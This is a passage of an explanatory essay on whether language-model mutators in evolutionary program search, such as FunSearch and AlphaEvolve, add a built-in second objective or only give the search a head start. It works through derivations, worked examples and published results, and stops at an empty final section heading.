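# Built-in preferences of language models used to mutate programs in evolutionary search

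## Program search with a language model, and what it means to retarget it

Evolutionary program search finds computer programs by repeated trial. It makes altered copies of existing programs, runs and scores them, and builds the next round from the better ones. In a recent family of these systems, a large language model writes the altered copies, and an ordinary piece of code, the evaluator, scores them. Because the evaluator encodes the user's goal, a user can retarget the search by writing a new evaluator and leaving everything else unchanged. However, the language model may have its own preference for readable code and well-known algorithms, which would persist whatever the evaluator measures.

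### The loop

Bin packing is a convenient example. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go immediately into a bin of fixed capacity. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. The search is for a program, a short rule that gives every open bin a priority, and each item goes into the bin with the highest priority. If an item of size 3 arrives when three open bins have 7, 4 and 3 units of room left, the textbook rule "first fit" puts it in the first bin, because that is the earliest one with enough room. "Best fit", another textbook rule, chooses the bin that will have the least room left over, so it puts the item in the third bin and fills it exactly.

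One turn of the loop, starting from first fit, runs as follows:

1. Choose parents. The search draws one or more programs from a store of programs it has already scored, favoring high scores. Here it draws first fit.
2. Build a prompt. The software pastes the parent's code into a text, often with its score and a description of the task.
3. Propose. The language model answers with a new rule.
4. Run. If the new code parses and respects the required format, the evaluator uses it to pack a fixed set of test items.
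5. Score. The evaluator turns the result into a number, for instance the count of bins with a minus sign in front, so that higher is better.
6. Keep or discard. A working program goes into the store, where it may become a parent. A broken one drops out.

Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum (2026) walk through such a turn in *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics*, a tutorial on search methods of this type. First fit needs 22 bins on their test set, and the model replies with best fit, which needs 19, the fewest possible for those items. They wrote the exchange in advance as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how models behave, but it shows what a step looks like when the model proposes a textbook algorithm.

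*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) reports new mathematical constructions and packing rules found with FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that follows this pattern closely. The user writes a fixed surrounding program, and the search evolves a single function inside it. Each prompt contains two parent functions, sorted by score and labeled as versions 0 and 1, followed by the header of a version 2 whose body the model fills in. The store consists of several separate populations, or islands. Every four hours the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each emptied island from a top program of a surviving one.

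Within an island, FunSearch groups together the programs that score the same on every test input, and draws group i with probability

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T),

where s_i is the group's score and T is a temperature. When T is low, nearly all draws come from the best groups. Inside a group the draw favors shorter programs. This last rule sits in neither the evaluator nor the language model: the designers wrote it into the choice of parents, and it survives any change of evaluator. But it only chooses among programs with identical scores, so it works as a tie-breaker and cannot directly trade score for brevity.

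FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop with the same six steps, except that the model usually returns search-and-replace edits instead of a complete function. The prompts differ more. FunSearch's contained little beyond earlier solutions, while AlphaEvolve's can also include instructions, equations, research papers, the output of earlier programs, and advice that a model wrote in a separate step. A sample prompt in the paper casts the model as an expert software developer and asks for an idea "inspired by your expert knowledge of optimization and machine learning". The sample reply adds layers to a neural network and replaces Adam, a standard training method, with its close relative AdamW. Such wording encourages established techniques regardless of what the evaluator measures, which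 is one reason to distinguish the model's own preferences from those introduced by its instructions.

### The mutator and its proposal distribution

The mutator is the part of the search that turns existing candidates into new ones. In the systems above, it is a prompted language model together with the software around it. Because a language model samples its text piece by piece, the mutator's output varies from call to call and is naturally described by a probability distribution. Chacón Sartori and colleagues call this the proposal distribution and write it q(x′ | r), the probability of obtaining program x′ when the prompt contains r. Here r is everything the prompt presents, including parents, scores, task description and instructions.

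In this definition, q describes the whole module. A parser, a validator and often a repair step that sends faulty code back for another try sit between the model and the store, and all of them affect which programs come out. A program that the validator always rejects has probability zero, however often the model writes it. The model version and sampling settings are also part of q, though the notation omits them. The evaluator is not, so scores can affect a proposal only through r, either by determining which parents go into the prompt or by appearing in it.

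Classical genetic programming (GP), the older form of evolutionary program search, also has a proposal distribution, but a much simpler one. GP usually stores a program as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. Its standard random edit, subtree mutation, picks a point in the tree and replaces everything from there down with a random subtree built from a list of allowed symbols. For example, the tree for (x0 × x1) + (1 − 0) has seven nodes. Suppose the mutation picks each node with equal probability and always replaces it with a single symbol, drawn evenly from x0, x1, 0 and 1. The chance that 1 − 0 turns into 1 is 1/7 × 1/4, or one in 28. It is equally likely to turn into 0, x0 or x1.

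*Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) shows a language model mutating the same expression. The system stores code as text rather than as a tree. Its mutation step composes a prompt, sends it to the model and checks the reply, keeping the parent unchanged if the format is wrong. The prompt asked the model to rephrase the expression using the listed symbols. The reply printed in the paper, (x0 × x1) + 1, is tidier than the original expression and has the same value. This is weak evidence, because it is a single reply and the word "rephrase" practically requests such an edit. One can calculate the probability of the tidy edit on paper for the random operator, but has to estimate it for the model by sampling many replies and counting.

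Genetic programming needs a hand-picked set of mutation operations for each problem. In the FunSearch paper, Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that a language model trained on large amounts of human code makes more effective suggestions than random edits do. They also say that such models, unlike traditional genetic programming, are naturally biased toward code with the traits of human code, and that this is one reason FunSearch's output is easy to interpret. Whether the bias also interferes with the search goal is a separate question that becomes pressing only when someone wants to change the goal.

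### Search that can take a new goal

Retargeting means giving a search process a new goal while leaving the rest of it unchanged. The idea appears in writing on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (2022) defines a general-purpose search process as one that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal. For example, a route finder accepts any start and destination on the map, and we can check its plan by seeing whether the route gets there.

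Wentworth argues that a search process would be retargetable because hard problems break into smaller problems of the same kind. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might pass through Sacramento, and finding the way to Sacramento is itself a route-finding problem. The process can call itself on each smaller problem only if it accepts new goals, rather than having Seattle built in.

This is also why some writers treat the ability to take a new goal as a mark of a real optimizer. A device that always produces one good result may be replaying a stored procedure, but if it produces a good result for each new goal, it must be doing some of the finding itself. The textbook meaning of optimization doesn't include retargetability, and a method can optimize for a single fixed target without it. But retargetability could help with alignment. Wentworth suggests that if a trained AI contained a search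 process that took its goal as a separate input, engineers could align the AI by replacing that input. This plan depends on the input containing the whole goal.

FunSearch generates whole candidates and discards the bad ones, an approach Wentworth calls "babble and prune". He does not have this approach in mind as the typical case, and he thinks human planning mostly works through constraints and subproblems. But his definition concerns inputs and outputs, so a loop like FunSearch's can still meet it.

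Evaluator-driven program search seems easy to retarget because its goal is a function in a separate file. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study of mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve, note that the system cannot modify the evaluation function. Novikov and colleagues divide the labor the same way: the human defines the "what" and AlphaEvolve works out the "how". In the commercial version, Google's service generates the candidates and the customer's own machines score them, as InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* reports. Retargeting is also quick. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and needed on average no more than a few hours to set up each one.

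A preference can persist when the goal of a search changes without being a competing goal. Efficient search needs rules of thumb, and Wentworth argues that the useful ones tend to depend on the environment and very little on the objective. For example, straight-line distance is a decent guide for a road trip between almost any two cities. Other shortcuts don't carry over to new objectives. A chess engine's tables of won endgames don't help a player trying to finish with as many pawns as possible. A language model's preference for conventional code might resemble either case, depending on whether it affects only the speed of the search or also its result.

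### Replacing the evaluator and nothing else

An evaluator swap retargets a system by replacing only its evaluator. Users seldom do exactly that, because the prompt usually describes the task too. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, an AlphaEvolve user expresses a goal through a problem statement that goes into the prompt, an initial program, and an evaluation function. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists the problem description as a required field of up to 5,000 characters, which the service inserts directly into the prompts. The user's evaluator can also return short written remarks with its scores, and these remarks go back to the model to help with later proposals.

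Sometimes part of the goal appears only in the prompt. When Novikov and colleagues searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, the evaluator rounded the entries of each solution to integers or half-integers. They used the prompt to ask, in plain English, for solutions that were already close to such values.

The wording of a prompt can matter a lot, as Georgiev and colleagues found when they changed only the prompt and kept the task the same. They were looking for small Nikodym sets in a plane over a finite field with q elements (q here is a number, not the proposal distribution). For every point in the plane, such a set must contain some line through that point, except possibly the point itself. With no hint, AlphaEvolve found sets of size q² − O(q log q). When the prompt also said that size q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q) was possible, the system promptly did much better and eventually reached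 that size. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, this means going from roughly 94,000 points below q² to about a million below. They report no repeated runs of this comparison. Novikov and colleagues tested removing the task-specific context from the prompt, using three random seeds on each of two problems, and the results were worse on both.

If someone changes the evaluator and the problem description together, and the search produces quite different programs, nobody can tell which change caused the difference. A fair test has to keep the same prompt wording and layout, model, sampling settings, validator, initial program and rule for choosing parents. The contents of r will still change during the run because a new evaluator promotes different parents, but that is how the new goal is supposed to affect the search. Even keeping the model fixed takes some care, because Google Cloud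 changes AlphaEvolve's default model as new ones appear. If a customer had created the same experiment on September 1 and November 1, 2026 without naming a model, the two would have run on different models.

If the prompt stays fixed when the evaluator changes, the model's proposals may score poorly simply because its instructions are out of date, which would not be evidence of a built-in preference. For example, the new evaluator might reward a packing rule for leaving large gaps while the prompt still contains the instruction to use fewer bins. The cleanest experiment uses a prompt that does not mention the goal. FunSearch comes closer to this than AlphaEvolve does, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that its model makes little use of context about the problem. But function names, comments and the starting program can also reveal the task. In FunSearch's bin-packing runs, the starting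 program was best fit.

Ordinary users who want a result have little reason to change only the evaluator. Over three months, the 11 mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues created more than 2,300 experiments, revising their problem statements and evaluators as they learned what the system did with them. When users revise both, success on many different problems doesn't show what changing the evaluator alone would do.

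There are three main positions on how a language model's built-in preferences affect program search. The first is that the model adds a second objective, a preference among programs that stays the same when the evaluator changes and can be traded against the score. The second is that the model's preference only gives the search a head start, and selection by score determines the final result. The third is that classical genetic programming is not a neutral standard either, since random edits to trees also make some programs more likely than others before the evaluator has scored anything.

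## The case that the mutator adds a second objective

Researchers who study language models as mutators usually describe the models' preferences as a bias or a prior. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) describes "implicit biases" that may steer programs toward standard structures from the training data, and concludes that mutation by a language model carries "a systematic bias toward structural homogeneity". *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a "rich prior encoded in an LLM's weights" and finds it useful on some tasks and misleading on others.

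Calling the bias a "second objective" goes beyond what either group claims. A bias might affect only which programs the search tries first, whereas a second objective would lower the final result's score on the user's objective. One can prove that this loss occurs in a simplified search.

### The derivation

Suppose the search keeps one program at a time and always replaces it with the mutator's variation, whatever the variation scores. This process is a neutral chain, and over a long run it visits each program x with some frequency π0(x), the baseline distribution. If the mutator often turns odd programs into conventional ones and seldom does the reverse, conventional programs have most of the probability under π0.

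The concentration can be extreme. In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar procedure on words. They gave a model a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A as 1 and Z as 26), asked for another such word, and fed the answer back in. They started 100 ten-step chains from different words, some of them nonsense. Of these, 89 converged to ATTITUDE with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 99 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

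The derivation assumes that the neutral chain is reversible: in the long run it moves from x to y exactly as often as from y to x. Physicists call this detailed balance. With q(y | x) for the probability that the mutator turns x into y, it means that

π0(x) · q(y | x) = π0(y) · q(x | y) for every pair of programs.

Now add selection. When the current program is x and the mutator proposes y, the search accepts y with probability

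a(x → y) = min(1, exp(β(f(y) − f(x)))),

where f is the evaluator's score and β is the selection strength. The search always accepts an improvement or a tie, and sometimes accepts a worse program. At β = 100 it accepts a drop of 0.01 about 37% of the time and a drop of 0.05 less than 1% of the time.

For any two programs, at least one of the two directions has an acceptance probability of 1. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore simple:

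a(x → y) / a(y → x) = exp(β(f(y) − f(x))).

Selection thus multiplies the traffic toward y, relative to the traffic back, by a factor that depends only on the scores. The distribution that balances the new traffic between every pair is

π(x) = π0(x) · exp(βf(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, put π into the balance condition together with the acceptance probabilities. The π0 factors cancel against q, as they did in the neutral chain, and the exponential factors cancel against the acceptance ratio. If the chain can get from any program to any other, this is the only distribution it can settle into.

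Taking logarithms and dividing by β doesn't change which program comes out on top, so the program that the search visits most often is the one that maximizes

f(x) + (1/β) · ln π0(x).

The search maximizes f(x) + (1/β) · ln π0(x). The user wrote f, but the second term comes from the mutator. It does not contain f, so it stays the same if the user replaces f with a new evaluator g.

Statisticians build algorithms on this principle deliberately. In *MCMC Methods for Functions*, Cotter, Roberts and colleagues (2012) design proposals that leave a chosen reference distribution unchanged, then accept or reject each candidate by comparing only how well it fits the data. The algorithm therefore samples from the reference distribution multiplied by an exponential of the fit. The reference is usually a Bayesian prior, which describes what the statistician believed before seeing the data, so they want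 it to influence the answer. They work with bell-curve references and continuous functions, but the same argument holds for a finite set of programs. The important difference is that the user of a program search doesn't choose the reference, because it comes with the language model.

The standard Metropolis-Hastings correction would remove the extra term. The search would multiply exp(β(f(y) − f(x))) by q(x | y)/q(y | x) before capping the acceptance probability at 1, which penalizes moves that the mutator proposes more readily than their reverses. The long-run frequencies would then be proportional to exp(βf(x)) alone. An evolutionary search that selects only on scores doesn't make this correction, so the mutator's biases affect the result.

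### A worked example

Suppose a conventional packing rule is 1,000 times more common under π0 than an unusual one, but the unusual rule scores 0.05 higher. In the long run, the search visits the conventional rule 1,000 · exp(−0.05β) times as often as the unusual one. It visits both equally often when 0.05β equals ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so β is about 138.

| Selection strength β | Which rule the search favors | Score lead that would offset a 1,000-fold preference |
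|---|---|---|
| 50 | conventional, 82 to 1 | 0.138 |
| 100 | conventional, about 7 to 1 | 0.069 |
| 138 | neither | 0.050 |
| 200 | unusual, about 22 to 1 | 0.035 |
| 300 | unusual, about 3,300 to 1 | 0.023 |

The search trades the mutator's preference for familiar programs against the score, and the right-hand column gives the rate. This rate stays the same when the evaluator is swapped. At β = 100, an unusual program that is 1,000 times rarer than a familiar one must score more than 0.069 higher to overcome that preference, whether the score measures bins, running time or anything else.

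The exchange rate also depends on the selection strength, β. Doubling β halves the amount of score given up for the model's preference, so the preference has no fixed weight. An advocate of the second-objective claim can accept this, since the weight of any objective depends on what it competes with. But when selection is very strong, the mutator has little influence on the choice between programs with clearly different scores.

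### The same formula as a deliberate penalty

The same distribution also solves a problem in which the second objective is explicit. Suppose someone may choose any distribution π over programs and wants to maximize

(expected score under π) − (1/β) · D(π ‖ π0).

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(x)/π0(x)) over programs drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as π puts weight on programs that are rare under π0. Writing π* for the distribution from the derivation, π0(x) · exp(βf(x))/Z, one can rearrange the expression into

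(1/β) · ln Z − (1/β) · D(π ‖ π*).

The first part doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is never negative. So the best choice is π = π*, which makes the divergence zero.

Developers use this objective to fine-tune language models, where the score is a reward for good answers and the penalty keeps the trained model close to the original. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a different short proof of the result and describes the solution as the original model tilted exponentially by the reward. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through statistical physics, control theory and reinforcement learning, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

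This equivalence is the best reason to use the word "objective". In fine-tuning, developers include the penalty in what they optimize. Nobody wrote a penalty into the simplified program search, but the long-run result is the same as if somebody had. The search reaches that result differently, though, since it never computes a divergence.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, in fine-tuning, two answers with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the original model, no matter how weak the penalty is. In the program search, stronger selection therefore does not correct the mutator's preference among programs with equal scores. If two packing rules both need 19 bins and one is 1,000 times more common under π0, it stays 1,000 times more common at every β. Ties are common when the score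 is a small whole number, as in bin packing.

### The parallel in evolutionary biology

Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, found the corresponding result for natural evolution. They drew an exact mathematical analogy between certain models of evolution and thermodynamic systems, and used it to calculate how often a finite population carries each genotype in the long run. Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, extended the result from one population model to all reversible ones.

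In their setting, mutations are so rare that nearly the whole population has the same genotype at any time. A new mutation appears in one individual, and its descendants either die out or take over. Mutation therefore plays the part of the proposal, and takeover plays the part of acceptance. If evolution without selection is reversible and visits genotype σ with frequency π0(σ), then evolution with selection visits it with a frequency proportional to

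π0(σ) · (fitness of σ)^ν = π0(σ) · exp(ν · ln(fitness of σ)).

The exponent ν depends only on population size. It corresponds to β in the program search, and the logarithm of fitness corresponds to the score. In a small population, a slightly worse mutation often takes over by chance, so selection is weak and the mutation process has more influence. *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* gives the conversion for a standard population model: β is twice the effective population size, which is roughly the number of breeding individuals. By that rule, if a genotype has a 5% fitness advantage but would be 1,000 times rarer than its rival under mutation alone, it becomes as likely as its rival in a population of about 70.

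Biologists describe the π0 term in the language of thermodynamics rather than as a second kind of fitness. According to *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations*, Sella and Hirsh treated mutation bias as a "chemical potential", while another group called it a mutational entropy. "Entropy" fits because much of π0 can come from the number of genotypes that give each outcome. *Evolution of new regulatory functions on biophysically realistic fitness landscapes* (Friedlander, Prizak and colleagues, 2017) models what happens after a cell acquires a spare copy of a gene that switches other genes on. Fitness is highest when the two copies specialize, but about 10,000 times as many genotypes have no working regulation. If we ignore differences within each group, selection outweighs this imbalance only when 2N times the fitness gap exceeds ln 10,000, or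 about 9.2, where N is the population size.

Broken regulation is common in that model only because there are many more ways for regulation to be broken than to be specialized. A style of program could likewise dominate a neutral chain because the language allows a huge number of programs in that style, even if the mutator does not favor it. The formula does not distinguish this from a preference, so a high baseline frequency is not enough to show that the mutator has one.

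### Where the derivation can fail

Real chains need not be reversible. Suppose three programs, A, B and C, have scores of 0, 0.05 and 0.10, and the mutator always turns A into B, B into C, and C into A. Without selection, the chain spends a third of its time on each. At β = 100, the formula predicts that the search will visit B about 148 times as often as A. In fact, the search visits A and B equally often because it leaves each immediately for a better program. It spends nearly all its time on C. The mutator still shapes the outcome, but its influence is no longer a separate term that stays the same when the scores change. Gurkan and colleagues found loops averaging three to six programs in their neutral chains. These loops would break reversibility if the chains tend to run around them in one direction.

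Song and colleagues tested reversibility directly. In a reversible chain, each state can be assigned a number, its potential, so that the difference between any two potentials gives the logarithm of the ratio between forward and backward moves. They fitted potentials to 50,228 moves made by a system that uses a loop much like FunSearch's to search for formulas that fit measured data. For pairs of formulas with moves in both directions, predicted and observed ratios had a correlation of 0.92. The same procedure gave a correlation of 0.00 on data with shuffled destinations and 0.97 on simulated data from a perfectly reversible chain. Reversibility was a rougher approximation in the word tasks, where correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, and it failed when the states were meaningless strings of digits, where correlations were about 0.4.

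These results make it plausible that the assumption holds approximately for meaningful code. But the 0.92 figure is based on 1,317 pairs, and for another 18,935 pairs the researchers saw moves in only one direction, often just once. Taken at face value, the potentials imply large preferences. A simple formula with an exponential curve had a potential of −3.3, and a four-parameter formula with a hyperbolic tangent had one of 5.7. In a reversible chain, that gap of 9 would make the simple formula about 8,000 times as common as the other. The models also tended to move toward formulas with low potential even when these did not fit the data better, as we would expect if the mutator adds a second objective.

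However, the prompts in that experiment described the task and included feedback from the evaluator, so the potentials mix the models' general leanings with their guesses about what would solve the problem. Most program searches have the same difficulty, because their prompts also include information about scores. If q depends on f, then so does π0, and swapping the evaluator changes both terms of the formula.

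A model that understands the new scores may propose programs that suit the new goal, so that the mutator's term moves in the same direction as the evaluator's. This could help or hurt the user. Redko and colleagues give a reason to expect limits on this effect. In a classical optimizer, feedback updates the parameters that produce the next candidate, whereas in a search with a language model, it changes only the prompt and the model's weights stay fixed. A defender of the second-objective claim can therefore argue more narrowly that part of ln π0 follows the evaluator, part does not, and only the fixed part counts as the second objective. Algebra can't determine how large that fixed part is.

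The derivation also assumes that the chain can reach every program and has time to settle. A program that the mutator never produces has a baseline frequency of zero, and no score advantage can make up for that. This hard limit on the search is worse for the user than a preference that enough score can outweigh. A run that ends early may mostly reflect its starting program. Many real systems also keep the best program found so far, whatever its style, and the main objection to the claim is based on that rule.

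### When a bias counts as an objective

The formula alone can't settle whether "objective" is the right word, because any probability distribution can be written in the same way. A loaded die that lands on six half the time behaves as if it were maximizing the logarithm of each face's probability, plus some noise, but calling that an objective explains nothing about the die. The claim about mutators has more content because it implies that π0, measured once without an evaluator, should help predict what the search finds under many different evaluators.

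In *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that moves toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The definition doesn't require intentions or beliefs, so a mutator could qualify. The word chains that ended at ATTITUDE from nearly any start come close to meeting it. But such a tendency might still be harmless if, like Wentworth's rules of thumb, it affects only how quickly the search reaches its result, not what that result is.

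Three tests follow from this for the evidence on real systems:

1. The pull exists without an evaluator. Neutral chains from different starting programs should drift toward the same kinds of program. If they don't, an apparent preference may have come from the scores or the starting point. Every mutator has some baseline distribution, so the drift should also be stronger than the sheer number of such programs would explain.

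2. The pull costs score when the best solution lies elsewhere. On a task whose best program is unfamiliar, the search should tend to settle on a familiar program with a lower score. If a longer run closes the gap, the preference only slowed the search down. It also matters whether the model could have written the better program at all. A model that can't produce valid code in a rare programming language scores badly because it lacks the skill, which is different from trading score for familiarity.

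3. The user cannot readily set or remove the pull. If it disappears when the user edits one line of the prompt, it is better described as a default setting. In principle, a user could always cancel it by subtracting (1/β) · ln π0(x) from the score, or by using the corrected acceptance rule. GX-Chen and colleagues do something similar in fine-tuning when they raise the reward for good answers that the original model rarely gives. But they can read the original model's probabilities directly, whereas the user of a program search would have to estimate π0 from long neutral chains, in which most unusual programs would never appear. What matters in practice is whether something cheaper works, such as a different prompt or a different model.

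## The case that the mutator only gives the search a head start

The formula in the previous section describes how often a search visits each program, but a user usually cares only about the best program it finds. In the packing example at β = 100, the search visits the conventional rule about seven times as often as the unusual rule, which scores 0.05 higher. A user who saves the run's top-scoring program still gets the unusual rule, because the search only has to visit it once.

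Elitist selection never discards the best-scoring candidate found so far. The mutator proposes programs, and the evaluator determines which of them the search keeps. A mutator's preference for conventional code therefore gives conventional programs a head start. When the best program is unconventional, the search takes longer to find it, but the evaluator still defines the goal.

If the mutator has a probability of at least ε of proposing the best program, whatever programs the search currently holds, then the chance of missing it n times in a row is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. If ε is one in 1,000, the chance of still having missed it after 5,000 proposals is below 1%. Everything else about the proposal distribution affects only how long the search takes to find the best program.

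Real systems come close to elitist selection. Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain that a FunSearch user can retrieve the highest-scoring program at any point in the run, and that when the system periodically purges islands, it spares the one holding that program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to code for computing on encrypted data, describes a database that accepts only top-ranked, correct programs back. The database also keeps programs that vary in traits such as length and complexity, which can protect an unusual program that isn't yet the best.

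### How long a better program takes to appear

If the mutator proposes a program with probability q on each try, the search needs 1/q proposals on average to find it. The chance of finding it is about 63% within 1/q proposals and 95% within 3/q.

A program that the model has a 2^−40 chance of proposing would take about 1.1 trillion proposals to find, on average. FunSearch's published results used on the order of a million samples, or about 2^20, so a run of that size would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. But an evolutionary search can build the program over several edits. Suppose the program is four edits away from the starting point, each edit has a probability of 2^−10, and each one raises the score. The search keeps each edit and looks for the next one from there, so each edit takes 1,024 proposals on average, and all four take 4,096.

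The table divides the same 2^−40 into different numbers of steps. It assumes that the search always builds on its latest improvement.

| Number of retained steps | Probability of each step | Average number of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^−40 | 1.1 trillion |
| 2 | 2^−20 | 2.1 million |
| 4 | 2^−10 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 2^−5 | 256 |

The main reason to expect that selection can overcome a strong preference is that it keeps each useful edit while the search waits for the next. The waits therefore add up, instead of multiplying as they would if all the edits had to occur at once. If the model's preference for conventional code makes one of the four edits 1,024 times rarer, the average wait rises from 4,096 proposals to about 1.05 million. A search as long as FunSearch's could still succeed despite that delay, and it would end with the same program.

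### When a longer run does not help

The proof fails if the mutator never proposes the better program, either because a validator rejects it or because the sampling settings discard the least likely continuations. In practice, the search also won't find a program that is possible but very improbable if no rewarded steps lead to it.

Steps that earn no score are a more common problem. Suppose the second of the four edits lowers the score unless the third accompanies it. If the search discards the intermediate program, the mutator must make both edits at once, which has a probability of 2^−20. The average wait again rises to about 1.05 million proposals, even though each edit is as likely as before. The effect of the mutator's preferences therefore depends on how the score changes between edits, and a preference that would slow the search only slightly if every edit raised the score can block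 it when two edits must be made together.

The search remains biased between equally good programs however long it runs. Suppose two programs share the maximum score, and on each try the mutator proposes the familiar one with probability 2^−8 and the unfamiliar one with probability 2^−12. The familiar program is 16 times as likely to be proposed, so the search finds it first with probability 16/17, or about 94%. If only a strictly better program can replace the current best, the first one found is never replaced. If an equally good program can also replace it, the formula applies again, and the mutator's preference determines how often the search holds each one.

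The proof also assumes that the mutator can still reach the better program, whichever programs the search has kept. But the mutator's proposals depend on the parents in the prompt, and a familiar program that scores well may lead to more programs like itself. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four evolutionary coding systems on 16 tasks. About 30% of the lines of code the mutators added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. Nearly every run brought back deleted lines in this way, so the number of proposals overstates how much new code a search tries.

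Finally, elitist selection preserves the program with the best score, which is not always the program the user wants. Ten of the tasks came from programming contests, and Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the successive best programs from some runs on the contests' private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on. On one problem, one system's private rating rose by 1,606 points, while another's fell by 1,610 points even though its public score had improved. Strong selection reduces the influence of the mutator's preferences but increases the influence of flaws in the evaluator.

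### Repairing several bugs at once

The head start can be very large. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared a language model with a classical GP operator on a small repair task. The model had 300 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It had learned to predict human programmers' edits to code on GitHub, given the original file and a short message describing the change.

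The task was to repair a function that adds four input bits and returns the remainder after division by two. The researchers introduced up to five bugs, first misnaming the four variables one at a time and then changing the divisor from two to three. Each mutator made many independent attempts to fix the function in a single mutation.

The GP operator's success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs grew. It never fixed all five bugs in 100,000 attempts, which suggests a true rate below about 3 in 100,000. The language model fixed all five at once. Its success rate was steady through the first four bugs and dropped only with the fifth, a different kind of mistake. On a second task, where the bugs were wrong signs in a quadratic formula, adding a second bug significantly reduced the GP operator's success rate but did not affect the model's.

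In Python, a single misnamed variable makes the whole function crash, so if four are misnamed, correcting only three of them doesn't raise the score. A random operator would have to make all four corrections by chance in one mutation. The language model recognizes a pattern and makes the changes together, so it can reach a working function where the random operator would get stuck.

The comparison favored GP in some respects. Lehman and colleagues tuned its mutation rate by hand and restricted it to replacing single symbols, the kind of edit these bugs required. But the model had the message "Fixed bugs." and a comment stating what the function should return, neither of which the GP operator could use. More importantly, the correct answer was ordinary code and the bugs were departures from it, so the model's preference favored the result the user wanted. The experiment therefore can't show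 how much the same preference would hinder the search when the best program looks strange. Lehman and colleagues note that GP still has an advantage when the target programs are far from anything in the model's training data.

The main experiment in "Evolution through Large Models" started from simple hand-written examples and produced hundreds of thousands of working programs that build walking robots for Sodarace, a simulated world that the original model had not seen in training. The model often inserted meaningless comments, such as "acrylic of current (m)". A pressure toward shorter programs eventually removed most of them. This is a small example of selection overcoming a tendency of the mutator, but it required a pressure against that tendency. Selecting only for how far the robots walked would not have removed the comments, because comments don't affect how a program runs.

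### Results beyond the known solutions

These searches can improve on the published record, which they could not do if the mutator only returned what it had memorized. FunSearch did so on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest collection of points in a certain grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, more than anyone had found before. The search began with a function that gave every point the same priority. Earlier record sets in high dimensions came from combining smaller ones in complicated ways, and nobody gave FunSearch those methods. On a related problem, it raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with dimension, from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

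Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that a result better than the best known one cannot have come straight from the training data. This refutes the idea that the search merely retrieves solutions, but it is weaker evidence about a preference for conventional code, because a short, conventional-looking program can generate a new mathematical object. The fixed surrounding program also contributed to the result by adding points greedily in order of priority. The 512-point set shares some properties with the Hill cap, a known optimal set in six dimensions. The exact maximum is known only up to six dimensions, so no one can measure how much a preference for familiar structure may have reduced the size of the set found in eight.

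FunSearch's results also depended little on which language model supplied the mutations, provided that the model had trained on enough code. Similarly, *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system running on models with downloadable weights, matched or exceeded AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. If each model's own preferences determined where a search ended, changing the model should make more difference. However, all of these models were trained on human code, so switching between them wouldn't remove a preference that they share, and programs with equal scores can still differ.

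AlphaEvolve's record is broader. According to Smith's (2026) summary in *The Little Scientist*, it matched or beat the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and set a new record on about 20%. It also made the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's method for multiplying 4 × 4 complex matrices. Georgiev and colleagues mention that another team used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best answer to problems such as finding the shortest tour.

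These figures are consistent with the head-start view but don't establish it. On about 55% of the problems, AlphaEvolve only matched the record, and there the known solution may be optimal or the search may have stopped at something familiar. On the remaining quarter, it may have fallen short because of the mutator's preferences or because the problems are hard. Some credit for the successes also belongs to people, such as the mathematicians Bäuerle and colleagues studied, who kept revising their evaluators. In the arithmetic above, an expert who revises the evaluator can turn an unrewarded step into a rewarded one.

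### Original formulas with borrowed numbers

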